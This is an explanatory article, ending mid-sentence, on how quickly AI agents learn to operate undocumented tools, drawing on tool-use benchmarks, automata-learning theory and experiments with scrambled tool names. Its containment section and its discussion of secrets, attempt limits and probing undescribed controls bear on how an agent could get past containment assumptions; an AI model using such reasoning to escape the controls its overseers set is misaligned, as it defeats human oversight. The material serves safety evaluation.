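# How fast AI agents can learn to operate undocumented tools and control interfaces

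## What it means to learn an undocumented interface

An undocumented interface is a set of commands, buttons, messages or controls with no accurate description of what each one does. People run into such interfaces in old company software and in machines whose manuals have disappeared. AI agents, which are language models that can take actions and see the results, do too, and can sometimes work out by trial and error how a system behaves.

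*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case in which an agent has to find a passcode on a simulated computer. The agent has a list of commands, but they have random names such as `fn_d588`, and the list does not show what inputs they take. The agent needs a command that reads files, which would be easy to find if it were named `read_file`. It guesses `fn_d588` and gets an error, then tries `fn_32e7`, and the output contains a clue that points to an environment variable (a named setting that the operating system stores). Another command, `fn_b2b9`, returns the value of that variable, which is the passcode. Even errors help, because a call with the wrong inputs returns a message that lists the right ones.

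### Agents, interfaces and harnesses

*I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025) defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The language model itself only produces text, some of which takes the form of tool calls. Ordinary software carries out each call and adds the result to the text that the model reads, and the model then produces its next step. A tool can be anything from a calculator to a full desktop, according to the textbook chapter in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

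*OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) breaks a tool into its name, documentation, parameters (the inputs it takes) and the code it runs when called. The model reads the first three but does not normally see the code, so it has to learn anything else about the tool's behavior from the results of calls.

An interface is the set of actions a system accepts and the responses it gives. An application programming interface (API) is a set of functions that one program offers to others. To get the weather in New York, for example, a program supplies the name of a weather function and the city, and gets data back. A graphical interface is the screen that people use, and an agent operates it through screenshots, clicks, scrolling and typing. The physical controls of a machine are also an interface. A protocol is a set of rules for which messages two systems exchange, and in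 what form and order. The Model Context Protocol, for example, is a standard way to connect tools to language models. It does not guarantee that a tool's description is correct, and Hallinan and colleagues note that tools connected this way have documentation of uneven quality.

The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act. The AI company Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that a test of an agent always tests the harness and the model together. The same model may therefore seem to learn faster in a harness that lets it keep notes. To remove this source of variation, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) used the same harness for every model in their efficiency benchmark in *Beyond Task Success*.

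### Three sources of competence

An agent that operates a tool correctly may be relying on documentation, prior knowledge, or what it has learned by trying the tool.

Documentation describes what a function does and returns, and what inputs it takes. Patel, Jagmohan and Vempaty (2025) stress that agents need the first to choose a function and the second to call it properly. In *Learning API Functionality from Demonstrations for Tool-based Agents*, they add that documentation is often missing, outdated, inconsistent or private.

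Prior knowledge comes from the model's training. A name, label or icon that prompts the model to use this knowledge is a semantic cue. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured the strength of this knowledge by giving six models 300 requests without a tool list. They sampled ten answers to each request and counted how often a model named the same tool. Depending on the model, the most common name accounted for an average of 61 to 78 percent of the answers. The models thus favored particular tools without being shown any. Prior knowledge helps when the real tool matches it and hurts when it does not. The models made more errors after the researchers replaced the expected tool with an equivalent one under another name.

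Tool designers use the same effect. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends unambiguous parameter names, such as `user_id` instead of `user`. Anthropic's engineers also found that their model, Claude, retrieved information more precisely when they replaced arbitrary strings of letters and digits with meaningful names.

A probe is an action that an agent takes to learn how a system responds, rather than to advance the task. In practice, probes and ordinary attempts are hard to separate, since a failed attempt can be just as informative. *ToolCompass* (2026) distinguishes trials of tools that could plausibly do the job, which produce useful feedback, from trials of unrelated tools, which use up the interaction budget (the number of actions or amount of time the agent is allowed).

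An example from Patel and colleagues shows the sources working together. An agent has to answer an email from a colleague, and it identifies the right function by its name, `reply_email`. The function needs the email's identification number, which the agent doesn't have, so the agent makes one up. The function returns "Email not found", and from this error the agent learns that it has to look up the number first. It then searches the mailbox, finds the real number and sends the reply.

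Responses can also mislead. Patel and colleagues mention a function that reports a successful delivery when the email has gone to the wrong person. An agent that judges only by that report will learn the wrong lesson. Some interfaces also have hidden dynamics, which are rules that link actions to effects but don't appear on the screen or in the response. The agent has to infer them by comparing what it did with what changed.

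### What ordinary benchmarks measure

Most tests of tool use supply clear names and good descriptions. Hallinan and colleagues count ToolBench, APIBench and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard among the benchmarks that assume near-perfect specifications. Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026) similarly argue in *Lomekwi* that the model can already operate the tools in popular benchmarks because of its training or the documentation. They extend the point to Voyager, an agent that explored Minecraft and built its own library of skills. Voyager ran on GPT-4, which had basic knowledge of Minecraft from its training, so it did not have to discover, for example, that zombies drop rotten flesh.

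A high score on such a test shows that an agent can follow a description or recognize a familiar kind of tool, but it is weak evidence that the agent could learn an unfamiliar one.

The success rate has a further weakness, because an agent can succeed without learning anything. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues study agents that may assemble a tool or do the work by hand, and they write the chance of success as

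S = C × R × E + G.

Here C is the chance that the agent gathers the parts, R the chance that it builds the tool once it has them, E the chance that it finishes the task once it has built the tool, and G the chance that it finishes by brute force without the tool. Suppose one agent has C = 0.9, R = 0.8, E = 0.9 and G = 0.05, and another has the same C and E but R = 0.1 and G = 0.62. Both succeed about 70 percent of the time, but the first agent's successes nearly always come from discovering the tool, while the second's mostly come from brute force. Building a tool differs from learning to operate one, but in both cases a success rate can hide whether the agent succeeded by discovery or by brute force.

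To measure only what an agent learns by probing, researchers remove the descriptions and replace the labels, as in benchmarks with scrambled tool names. This removes most semantic cues, but the agent still has its general knowledge. For example, it can recognize a list of network adapters even if the command that returned it has a meaningless name. Toh and colleagues describe their scrambled commands as a worst case. Real systems tend to keep some meaningful labels, so a scrambled test probably understates how fast an agent would learn a typical system. The exception is a system with wrong labels, where prior knowledge misleads the agent.

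### Two kinds of opacity

Hallinan and colleagues call a tool opaque when its documentation does not explain how to use it well or when it fails, and they distinguish two causes of this opacity.

Documentation opacity means that a tool behaves in a regular way that someone could write down, but its description is missing or wrong. Examples include old systems that depend on the unwritten knowledge of a few employees and tools whose behavior has changed since the manual appeared. To create this condition, Hallinan and colleagues took simple functions, such as one that computes the area of a polygon, gave them anonymous names and deleted their descriptions. In easier versions, they restored part of the information.

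Intrinsic opacity means that a tool's behavior is too complex to describe fully. A search engine may take only a line of text, but even its creators cannot predict how it will rank the results for every query. Complex simulations and tools that contain a language model are also intrinsically opaque.

This difference affects how fast an agent can learn. It can work out what a polygon function does from a few well-chosen calls, and then there is little left to learn. Each query to a search engine shows only a sample of the engine's behavior, so the agent learns gradually which queries work.

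However, the two categories do not correspond perfectly to how much trial and error an interface requires. In one test of intrinsic opacity, the agent plays chess by choosing among tools that each suggest a move. The tools look identical but run a chess engine at different strengths. One sentence of documentation could give the strength of each tool, but without it the agent may need to compare many moves or whole games, because a single move reveals very little about a tool's strength.

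### Measures of speed

There are at least four ways to measure how fast an agent learns: the number of actions, elapsed time, the number of tokens and cost. Tokens are the pieces of text, often words or parts of words, that a model reads and writes. Companies usually charge by the token.

An approach that does well on one measure can do badly on another. Anthropic gives the example of a browser agent, which can extract a page's underlying text quickly but with many tokens, or work from screenshots more slowly with fewer. The table compares two invented agents that learn the same interface. Agent A tries things rapidly, taking 2 seconds and 500 tokens per action, at $10 per million tokens. Agent B thinks for longer, taking 15 seconds and 3,000 tokens per action, but its model costs $3 per million.

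| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Better |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Actions | 60 | 20 | B |
| Elapsed time | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | A |
| Tokens | 30,000 | 60,000 | A |
| Cost | $0.30 | $0.18 | B |

The times are correct only if the interface responds instantly. If each response takes *d* seconds, A needs 60 × (2 + *d*) seconds and B needs 20 × (15 + *d*). The two are equal at *d* = 4.5. On a machine that takes 30 seconds to respond, A needs 32 minutes and B only 15.

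The right measure depends on the question. The number of actions matters most when each one could break something or leave a trace in a log. Elapsed time matters when a person may step in, and money limits how often someone can repeat the attempt. ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with no stated rules, bases its scoring on action efficiency, meaning how few actions an agent needs compared with people.

Counting actions also requires deciding what counts as one action. Liu and colleagues observe that a single program can replace several manual operations, and they record tool calls separately from generation rounds, the turns in which the model produces output. They also measure what share of an agent's calls contributes new evidence. In one of their examples, two models reach the same answer, one in 3 steps and the other in 15, but only 2 steps in each run contribute new evidence. Their method gives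 no credit to failed calls. This is reasonable when the agent has usable tools from the start, but it would undercount learning in the passcode case, where an error message reveals the inputs a command takes.

A single run is a poor guide to how fast an agent learns, because an agent's results vary between attempts. Anthropic distinguishes the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds from the chance that all of them do. Over three independent attempts, an agent that succeeds 75 percent of the time has about a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once and about a 42 percent chance of succeeding every time. The lower figure is more useful to a business that wants a dependable assistant, while the higher one is more useful to someone who has to keep an agent out of a system.

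### Learning within and across sessions

A model's parameters usually do not change while it works, so what the agent learns about an interface stays in the running record of its actions and their results. When the session ends, the agent loses whatever the harness has not saved.

Toh and colleagues tested one way of saving what an agent learns about an interface. Their harness keeps one file on what each command seems to do and how confident the agent is about it, and another on the steps that solved earlier tasks. The agent updates both files as it works, and the harness shows them to the model at every step. Hallinan and colleagues go further by having a second model study the records of past attempts and rewrite the tools' descriptions, so that later agents can use what earlier ones found.

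Keeping notes on an interface can greatly reduce the number of actions an agent needs. Suppose it takes 45 actions to discover how the interface works and 5 more to do each task. Over ten tasks, an agent that starts afresh each time needs 500 actions, while one that keeps accurate notes needs 95. If the interface later changes, which is known as drift, the notes become a source of errors. Toh and colleagues caution that old beliefs can persist unless the agent regularly prunes them.

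Training can also transfer experience between tools. *ToolCompass* groups tools from different applications by what they do, to help a model apply practice with one tool to others it has never seen. A model can improve this way without notes about the particular interface.

### Containment and dangerous-capability evaluation

A safety measure may depend on a containment assumption, which is a belief about what an agent cannot reach or operate. For instance, a building manager might assume that an agent with access to the old heating controls could do nothing with them because the only manual is on paper. How much protection this gives depends on how fast the agent can learn. If 50 harmless commands are enough to work out the controls, the lack of a digital manual may delay the agent by only minutes, but if a wrong command sets off an alarm, the agent may never get that many attempts.

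A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do things that would allow serious harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping to make biological weapons. It requires elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools and a sufficient budget. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that most evaluations of AI risk tend to underestimate the worst case.

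An agent that needs 200 actions to understand a control system will fail a test that stops at 100, even if no such limit would apply outside the test. External evaluators are especially likely to face this problem. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that they often have little time, limited access to the model and limited information about it.

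## How many trials any learner needs: results from theory

Since the 1950s, mathematicians and computer scientists have studied how to work out the behavior of an unknown machine. They treat the machine as a black box, so the learner can choose inputs and see outputs but cannot look inside. The main difficulty is that the same input can have different effects at different times, depending on the machine's hidden internal state.

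*Lower Bounds for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Garhewal and Vaandrager, 2023) gives the example of a coffee machine whose coffee button does nothing visible until the user has inserted two coins. After the first coffee, one more coin is enough for a second. Someone who presses the button once and sees nothing might conclude that it is broken, but the result depends on how many coins the machine has counted.

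A finite-state machine models such a device. It has a fixed number of states, and the current state and input together determine the output and the next state. According to *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), many tasks for AI agents have this form, including sequences of API calls.

Edward Moore's "Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956) describes someone pressing the buttons of a sealed machine and trying to work out its structure from the outputs. Moore showed that if two states of an *n*-state machine differ, some sequence of at most *n* − 1 inputs will tell them apart. But no finite experiment can identify a machine of unknown size, because a larger machine could behave identically up to that point and differently on the next press. Even when the learner knows the size, the number of inputs it needs can grow exponentially with the number of states, according to D'Souza's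 *Model Learning* (2020), which cites a review by Frits Vaandrager.

### Angluin's algorithm

Dana Angluin showed in 1987 that a learner can avoid this exponential growth if it has a teacher who knows the machine. Her algorithm, L\*, uses two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner enters a sequence of inputs from the starting state and sees the result. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete model of the machine, and the teacher either confirms it or gives a counterexample, a sequence of inputs for which the model predicts the wrong output.

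The learner records the results in an observation table. Each row stands for a sequence of inputs, and each column for a sequence to try afterward. If two rows differ, their sequences must have led to different states.

D'Souza works through a case equivalent to a lamp with two buttons, A and B. The lamp is on whenever the learner has pressed each button an even number of times, so it starts on. The learner does not know this rule.

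1. The learner presses A, and the lamp goes off. It resets the lamp and presses B, and the lamp goes off again. "Off" is a new result, so the learner adds a state for it and tries two more sequences: AA turns the lamp back on, and AB leaves it off.
2. It proposes a model with two states, "on" and "off". The teacher gives the counterexample BB, for which the model predicts that the lamp will be off.
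3. The learner adds B and BB to the table. A and B had looked the same, since both turn the lamp off. But one more press of A turns it on after A and not after B, so the two must lead to different states. The learner adds "one more A" as a column.
4. It proposes three states, and the teacher gives the counterexample ABB. The learner adds "one more B" as a column, which separates the state after B from the state after AB.
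5. It proposes four states, and the teacher confirms the model.

The final table has four distinct rows, one for each state:

| Buttons pressed | Lamp now | After one more A | After one more B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | On | Off | Off |
| A | Off | On | Off |
| B | Off | Off | On |
| A, B | Off | Off | Off |

The learner ran 27 different sequences, totaling 86 presses, to fill in the whole table. Researchers have since extended L\* to other kinds of machine, including some whose behavior is partly random. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) provides a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

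### A device with eight states and four buttons

Each counterexample reveals at least one new state, so a learner that uses L\* makes at most *n* − 1 wrong proposals. Easwaran (2005), in *Inferring Automata and its Application to Compositional Verification*, also derives a limit on the size of the observation table:

(*k* + 1) × (*n* + *m*(*n* − 1)) × *n*

Here *n* is the number of states, *k* the number of buttons and *m* the length of the longest counterexample. With 8 states, 4 buttons and counterexamples of up to 8 presses, the table has at most 5 × 64 × 8 = 2,560 entries.

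Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire later found a way to avoid most of these queries. The original algorithm adds every opening part of a counterexample to the table, while theirs uses a binary search to find one step where the model goes wrong. The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* give a limit of *n*²(*k* + 1) + *n* log₂ *m* membership queries for this approach. For the same device, that is 320 + 24 = 344 queries. No query needs more than 15 presses, so the total is at most 5,160 presses, or 86 minutes at one press per second, plus the time for resets.

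No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Kruger and colleagues prove a lower bound that also grows with the number of buttons and the square of the number of states. Some machines with 8 states and 4 buttons take any learner at least 36 queries, if each wrong proposal counts as three.

Real devices have no teacher to confirm a model, so researchers replace the equivalence query with many test sequences and treat the model as correct if none contradicts it. According to Vaandrager's review, in the pages that D'Souza reproduces, this can give certainty only if the learner knows a limit on the number of states. The review also describes a study of bank cards in which the software needed between 855 and 1,696 queries per card, including tests, to produce models with four to eight states. In another study, a Lego robot pressed the keys of a card reader for internet banking, and the resulting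 four-state model revealed a security flaw.

According to Kruger and colleagues, these tests usually outnumber the queries used for learning when the system is larger. But they also observe that one or two inputs are often enough to tell any two states of a practical system apart, and they present an algorithm that learns such systems without any equivalence queries.

### Devices that cannot be reset

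Every membership query begins in the starting state, so the learner must be able to reset the system. An agent can restart a simulator, but it usually can't return a company's live database to an earlier state. *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences* (Rivest and Schapire, 1989) presented the first provably effective algorithms for learning without a reset.

A homing sequence is a series of inputs whose outputs show which state the machine has ended in. For the lamp, pressing A and then B is enough. If the lamp is on after the second press, the learner has now pressed each button an even number of times. If it was on before the first press, both counts are now odd. If it was on only between the two presses, the count is even for A and odd for B. If it was never on, the count is odd for A and even for B.

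The learner cannot choose which state it ends in, so it keeps a separate table for each one and continues with the table that matches. Easwaran explains that this can multiply the work by the number of states. The device with eight states could need 8 × (344 + 7) = 2,808 rounds, each starting with a homing sequence. The learner also has to discover the homing sequence. If the machine has a state with no way out, the learner may get stuck there and never see the rest of the machine.

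A machine with many states is not always hard to learn. *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata* (Rivest and Schapire, 1994) describes a method that learned a machine based on Rubik's Cube, with about 10¹⁹ states, in about two minutes on a DEC MicroVAX. The method counts the different tests the machine allows instead of its states. For example, a row of ten switches has 1,024 states, but the learner only needs to keep track of 20 facts: whether each switch is on and whether it is off. The method works best when no action leads from two different states to the same state.

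### Combination locks

A combination lock is the hardest case. *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* (Ron and Rubinfeld, 1997) explains a proof that Angluin published in 1981. Only one sequence of inputs opens the lock, and all others produce the same response. A failed attempt therefore rules out only that combination, and whatever order a learner chooses, there is a lock for which the right combination comes last.

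A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, so a learner that tries them in random order needs about 5,000 attempts on average. Ten unlabeled buttons take only ten presses to learn if each has a visible effect that does not depend on the machine's state.

This is consistent with the limit for L\*, because the teacher in L\* reveals the combination. A lock with eight states and four buttons opens after the right seven presses, so there are 4⁷ = 16,384 possible combinations, yet L\* needs at most 344 membership queries. When the learner proposes that the lock never opens, the teacher has to reply with a counterexample, and every counterexample contains the combination.

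Without a teacher, a learner's speed depends on how easily it can reach every state. Ron and Rubinfeld measure this by the cover time, the number of random inputs that gives at least an even chance of visiting every state. They prove that such a learner can learn efficiently without a reset if the cover time is short. However, it must know in advance roughly how long the cover time could be, because it has no efficient way to tell a lock from a device that never responds. If an agent presses buttons on a panel 1,000 times and nothing happens, the panel may still do something.

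### Undescribed controls and secrets

A control is undescribed if nobody has explained what it does but its effect is visible when someone uses it. A secret is a value someone has picked from many possibilities, and a wrong guess reveals only that it is wrong. An extra unlabeled button adds one press to the search, while an extra digit in a code makes the search ten times as long.

Some interfaces fall between the two. Suppose a function needs three inputs, each with 20 possible values. If it responds to every mistake with "failed", an agent may have to try all 8,000 combinations. If the error message identifies which inputs are wrong, the agent can find each value separately, in at most 60 attempts.

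A secret also offers little protection if an undescribed control reveals it. In the scrambled-tools example from Toh and colleagues, the agent never guessed the passcode but found a command that returned it. A four-digit code is also easier to guess if it is based on a birthday, because there are only 366 possibilities.

### Proportional controls

A slider or dial can have hundreds of positions, but an agent may need only one probe to learn it if its effect is proportional to how far it is moved. For example, if dragging a slider 40 pixels turns an object 20 degrees, each pixel turns it 0.5 degrees. To turn the object 90 degrees, the agent has to drag the slider 90 / 0.5 = 180 pixels.

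One probe is enough because the rule has only one unknown number. Suppose instead that the first 10 pixels have no effect. The other 30 pixels then produced the 20 degrees, so each is worth two-thirds of a degree. A drag of 180 pixels would turn the object about 113 degrees, and a 90-degree turn would take 145 pixels. The first probe fits both rules, so the agent needs a second probe at another distance to choose between them.

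A larger probe also gives a more precise prediction. If the agent can misjudge the angle by up to 2 degrees, a 40-pixel probe narrows the result of the 180-pixel drag to between 81 and 99 degrees, while a 160-pixel probe narrows it to between 88 and 92.

### Noise, delay, drift and irreversible actions

If a device sometimes gives the wrong output, the learner can repeat each sequence and accept the most common result, as Ron and Rubinfeld describe for devices with a reset. If each reading has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, repeating each sequence nine times raises the 344 queries to 3,096 and still leaves about a one in four chance that at least one accepted result is wrong. Without a reset, noise also makes homing sequences unreliable, so the learner may not know which state the device is in.

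A slow response takes more time but no extra trials if the learner waits for it. An effect that appears only after further presses is a harder problem, because the learner may attribute it to the wrong button. In the theory, such a delay adds states, since the machine must store the presses that have not yet taken effect. With four buttons and a delay of two presses, 8 states can become 8 × 4² = 128.

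All of these limits assume that the machine stays the same, so drift undermines them. If an interface changes every 200 queries, a learner that needs 344 may never have a fully correct model.

Irreversible actions can end the search early. If one of ten unlabeled buttons permanently shuts down the device, an agent looking for another particular button has a 50 percent chance of pressing the shutdown button first. A limit on attempts can also end the search early, but it protects secrets much better than it protects undescribed controls. Three attempts give a 30 percent chance of finding a particular button among ten, but only a 0.03 percent chance of guessing a random four-digit code.

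### Prior knowledge

Prior knowledge reduces the number of trials by ruling out possibilities. An agent that recognizes a slider as proportional, for example, does not have to test every position.

If every probe has two possible results, ten probes can distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 machines. An agent that has narrowed an unfamiliar device down to 1,000 candidates therefore needs at least ten such probes in the worst case, and ten are enough only if each probe rules out about half of the remaining candidates. If the candidates are combination locks, each failed probe rules out only one, and the agent may need 999. Semantic cues can reduce the number of candidates before the first probe, but a misleading cue can cause the agent to rule out the correct one.

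### From ideal learners to language models

These results do not predict how many trials a language model will use. The limits for L\* assume a learner that remembers every result and draws every valid conclusion. A language model may need more trials because it can forget or misread what it has seen, although one that can run code could use a program to keep records. But it may need far fewer trials than the limit, because most interfaces are not worst cases and their names and error messages contain useful information. Only experiments, such as those that count calls to tools with scrambled names, can show which effect is larger.

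The limits also apply to learning the whole machine, which an agent rarely needs to do. For example, someone who wants one coffee does not need to know what happens after the third coin. *When Does Reward Teach State?* measures task success and knowledge of the hidden state separately.

*Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (2026) argues that L\* is impractical for computer-use agents because nobody can run one on a live interface thousands of times to build a model. It instead uses two to ten recorded runs and identifies only the states that every successful run must pass through. Recordings alone are a poor basis for learning the full machine. Easwaran notes that finding the smallest machine that fits a given set of recordings is NP-complete, which means nobody knows an efficient general method.

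The lower bound on the number of guesses needed to find a secret code applies to language models. A more capable model needs just as many guesses because each failed attempt reveals so little, as long as the code is random and nothing else in the system reveals it.

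## Experiments with unlabelled tools and APIs

Several research groups have tested how well language models learn to use tools that lack meaningful names or descriptions. The earlier hidden-passcode example comes from one of these tests, ScrambleToolBench, which Toh and colleagues published in August 2026.

### Twenty-eight tools with random names

The agent in ScrambleToolBench works on a simulated computer with 28 tools for jobs such as reading files, decoding text and checking network ports. Toh and colleagues gave the tools random names and replaced the input names with labels such as `arg_0`. They also randomized the output labels and replaced the words for success and failure with two random codes. Only the three commands for submitting an answer, skipping a task and ending the session keep their plain names.

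An episode consists of five tasks, and each task requires four of the tools. In one task, for example, the agent has to find a database process in a list of network connections and then use the process's name to look up a setting. The agent can take up to 100 actions per task. In the basic version, the names stay the same throughout an episode, so what the agent learns in one task can help it in the next. An episode counts as complete only if the agent solves all five tasks.

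Each of 15 models played 20 episodes. On average, they completed 93 percent of episodes with normal names and 32 percent with scrambled names, but results varied widely between models. The action counts in the table are averages over completed episodes.

| Model | Completed, normal names | Completed, scrambled names | Actions, normal names | Actions, scrambled names |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 25.1 | 80.8 |
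| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 25.2 | 94.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 25.6 | 115.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60% | 27.6 | 106.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 95% | 55% | 26.5 | 129.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 45% | 26.1 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 10% | 25.0 | 86.0 |
| Eight other models | 60–100% | 0–5% | 25.0–38.4 | 94.0–112.0 |

Three models completed every episode without help from names, although they needed three to five times as many actions. With only twenty episodes, a perfect score is still compatible with a true completion rate of about 84 percent. But chance cannot explain why some models completed every episode and others completed none.

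Many of the low scores reflect a lack of persistence. In every scrambled test that GPT-5.4 failed, it ended the session before using all its actions. Claude Sonnet 5 almost never gave up, and 97.5 percent of its failures across the scrambled tests came from running out of actions. A model that quits after a few errors may be unable to learn the tools, or it may not have tried for long enough.

How much an agent probes unfamiliar tools can depend heavily on its instructions. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues gave models long-division problems and up to 20 tools with meaningless names, one of which returned the answer. Qwen3.5 27B, which could usually do the division itself, made an average of 0.2 tool calls per problem and found the useful tool 2 percent of the time. When told that exactly one tool could solve the problem, but not which one, it averaged 5.6 calls and found the tool 60 percent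 of the time.

The style of the random names can also affect the result. In another test, Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues labeled objects with nonsense words, random strings or single letters. Claude Opus solved the most episodes with single letters, 26 out of 40, and made no errors tracking them. Part of the drop in ScrambleToolBench may therefore come from difficulty handling names like `fn_d588` rather than difficulty working out what the tools do.

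### The cost of discovering every tool

Toh and colleagues calculate how many calls an agent needs to see what every tool does. Nine of the 28 tools take no inputs, so one call to each is enough. The other 19 need two calls each: one to get the error message that lists the right inputs, and one to use them and see what the tool does. Even "File not found" is informative, because it shows that the tool looks for files. The total is

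9 × 1 + 19 × 2 = 47 calls.

This number is small compared with the theoretical limits, mainly because the tools only read information. Their responses do not depend on a hidden internal state, so each additional tool adds only one or two calls. The informative error messages also keep the number low. Nothing on the simulated computer can break, so a wrong guess wastes only one action.

The best agents started work before they had explored all the tools. In runs where the names later changed, Gemini 3.1 Pro had used about 21 of the 28 tools successfully by the end of the first task, and Claude Sonnet 5 about 22, and they discovered others in later tasks. With fixed names, Gemini averaged 42 actions on the first task and 6 on the fifth, while Sonnet went from 50 to 7. Each task takes at least five actions, one call to each of the four required tools and one to submit the answer. Both agents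 had therefore learned most of what they needed within about 100 actions.

At the highest reasoning setting, Sonnet generated 7,326 tokens per solved task and Gemini generated 1,584. Sonnet used 4.6 times as many tokens as Gemini but only 1.4 times as many actions.

### When the names change

A harder version tests how agents handle drift by making 7 of the 28 tools exchange names after each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash still completed 90 percent of episodes, and Claude Sonnet 5 completed all of them, but all three needed many more actions. The table shows the average number of actions per task for two of them.

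| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro, fixed names | Gemini 3.1 Pro, changing names | Claude Sonnet 5, fixed names | Claude Sonnet 5, changing names |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 41.6 | 40.5 | 50.4 | 45.9 |
| 2 | 16.5 | 30.0 | 25.9 | 33.4 |
| 3 | 8.2 | 33.6 | 20.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 | 9.0 | 26.8 | 12.7 | 32.9 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 24.3 | 7.0 | 43.2 |

The agents could have recovered more cheaply. Because the tools exchange names, each wrong result contains a clue about where to look next. Suppose an agent wants to read a file, and three tools have changed places:

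| Name | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Reads files | Lists users |
| Blue | Tests a connection | Reads files |
| Green | Lists users | Tests a connection |

The agent calls Red and gets a list of users. In its notes, Green listed users, so Green must now run something else. The agent calls Green and gets a connection test, which used to be Blue, so it calls Blue and gets the file reader. Toh and colleagues call this cycle tracing. Tracing a cycle of seven tools takes at most six extra calls, and the agent does not need to know how many tools have moved. A random search through all the names takes 14 extra calls on average to find a single tool.

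The chance that at least one of the four tools a task requires has moved is about 71 percent, so cycle tracing should add 0.71 × 6, or about 4.25, calls per task on average. From the second task on, Gemini used 23.7 more actions than the minimum of five, and Sonnet used 31.9 more. Toh and colleagues therefore conclude that the agents used five to eight times as many extra actions as necessary.

These ratios overstate the effect of the name changes, because the agents also used more than five actions per task when the names stayed fixed. The changes added about 19 actions per task for Gemini and 21 for Sonnet, between four and five times as many as cycle tracing needs. The shortcut also works reliably only for an agent that has already identified every tool, and neither agent had done so when the names first changed.

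A more direct test is whether the agents followed the clues they had. When a result pointed to a particular name, Gemini called that name within the next three actions 11.0 percent of the time, compared with 10.8 percent for an agent choosing at random among the names it knew. Sonnet did slightly better, at 14.1 percent compared with 10.6 percent for random choice. Both agents recovered almost entirely by searching rather than by following clues.

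Few real software updates would swap names in a closed loop, so this missed shortcut is weak evidence about how agents handle ordinary drift. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, describes more typical changes. A new version may add something, remove something, or keep a name but change what it means or where it points. The census compared 37,160 pairs of consecutive versions from 8,900 servers. However, the official registry does not keep versions of the tool definitions, so it can't be used to detect when a tool has started to behave differently.

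Agents that rely on old knowledge are vulnerable to silent changes like this. In one ScrambleToolBench episode, Qwen 3.6 27B had learned which command searched for files. After the names changed, the command returned empty lists. The model treated this as a problem with its search pattern and kept calling the same command with small variations. On average, Qwen made 3.7 calls per task that relied on what a name used to do, compared with 2.3 for Sonnet and 0.9 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

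### Faults, deadlines and memory

Toh and colleagues also tested two other disturbances. In one, 15 percent of valid calls returned a timeout, and in the other, some commands started a countdown of ten actions, after which the agent lost its progress. The average completion rate over the 15 models was 23 percent with changing names, 26 percent with timeouts, 19 percent with countdowns and 3 percent with all three together.

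This last figure understates the strongest agents' ability, because a single failed task makes the whole episode count as a failure. Under all three disturbances, Gemini 3.5 Flash completed only 25 percent of episodes but solved an average of 4.05 of the five tasks per episode. Claude Sonnet 5 completed no episodes but solved an average of 2.85 tasks.

The agents responded differently to timeouts. Sonnet repeated the call immediately 72 percent of the time, which is sensible when the fault is temporary. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open-weight model, never repeated the call immediately and often gave up on a tool it had identified correctly.

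Persistent notes on tools and past solutions helped most in the harder versions. Toh and colleagues tested four models with and without notes. On average, notes raised the completion rate by 14 percentage points with changing names and by 9 points with all disturbances combined. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained the most in the combined test, completing 10 of 20 episodes with notes and 4 without. With changing names, notes reduced the number of identical repeated calls it made from 38 to 25 per episode.

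Gemini did not discover cycle tracing from the notes, even though they contained much of the necessary information. It followed the clues 12.8 percent of the time, compared with 10.9 percent for random choice. When the names changed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed more episodes with notes than without them, but it also made more calls to outdated names.

Agents also do better when the model generates more reasoning before each action. With changing names, this raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate from 10 to 90 percent and Sonnet's from 60 to 100 percent. Toh and colleagues conclude that extra reasoning makes the search more exhaustive and uses more tokens, but does not improve deduction.

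The detailed results support the point about deduction but not the one about token use. At the lowest reasoning setting, all of Gemini's failures came from quitting early, so more reasoning mostly kept it searching, and its token use per solved task hardly changed. Sonnet never quit, and more reasoning made its search less wasteful, reducing its calls to tools it had already tried from 164 to 132. With changing names, Sonnet used the most tokens per solved task at the lowest setting because it spent many on failed attempts. It followed the clues about as often at the highest setting as at the lowest.

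### Turning experience into documentation

Researchers have also tried to turn experience with a tool into documentation that an agent can use later. In 2025, Patel and colleagues started with recordings of successful calls by agents that had the original documentation. They either gave these recordings directly to a new agent or had a model write documentation from them.

In a simulated online shop, OpenAI's o3-mini completed 79 percent of tasks with the original documentation. It completed 48 percent with five demonstrations of each function, and 10 percent with documentation that a model had written from the same demonstrations. In a simulated office, the demonstrations worked better than the original documentation, with completion rates of 42 and 24 percent. Patel and colleagues caution that many of the test tasks resembled those in the demonstrations, so the agent could copy calls without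 understanding the functions.

Most of the failures involved the inputs to a function:
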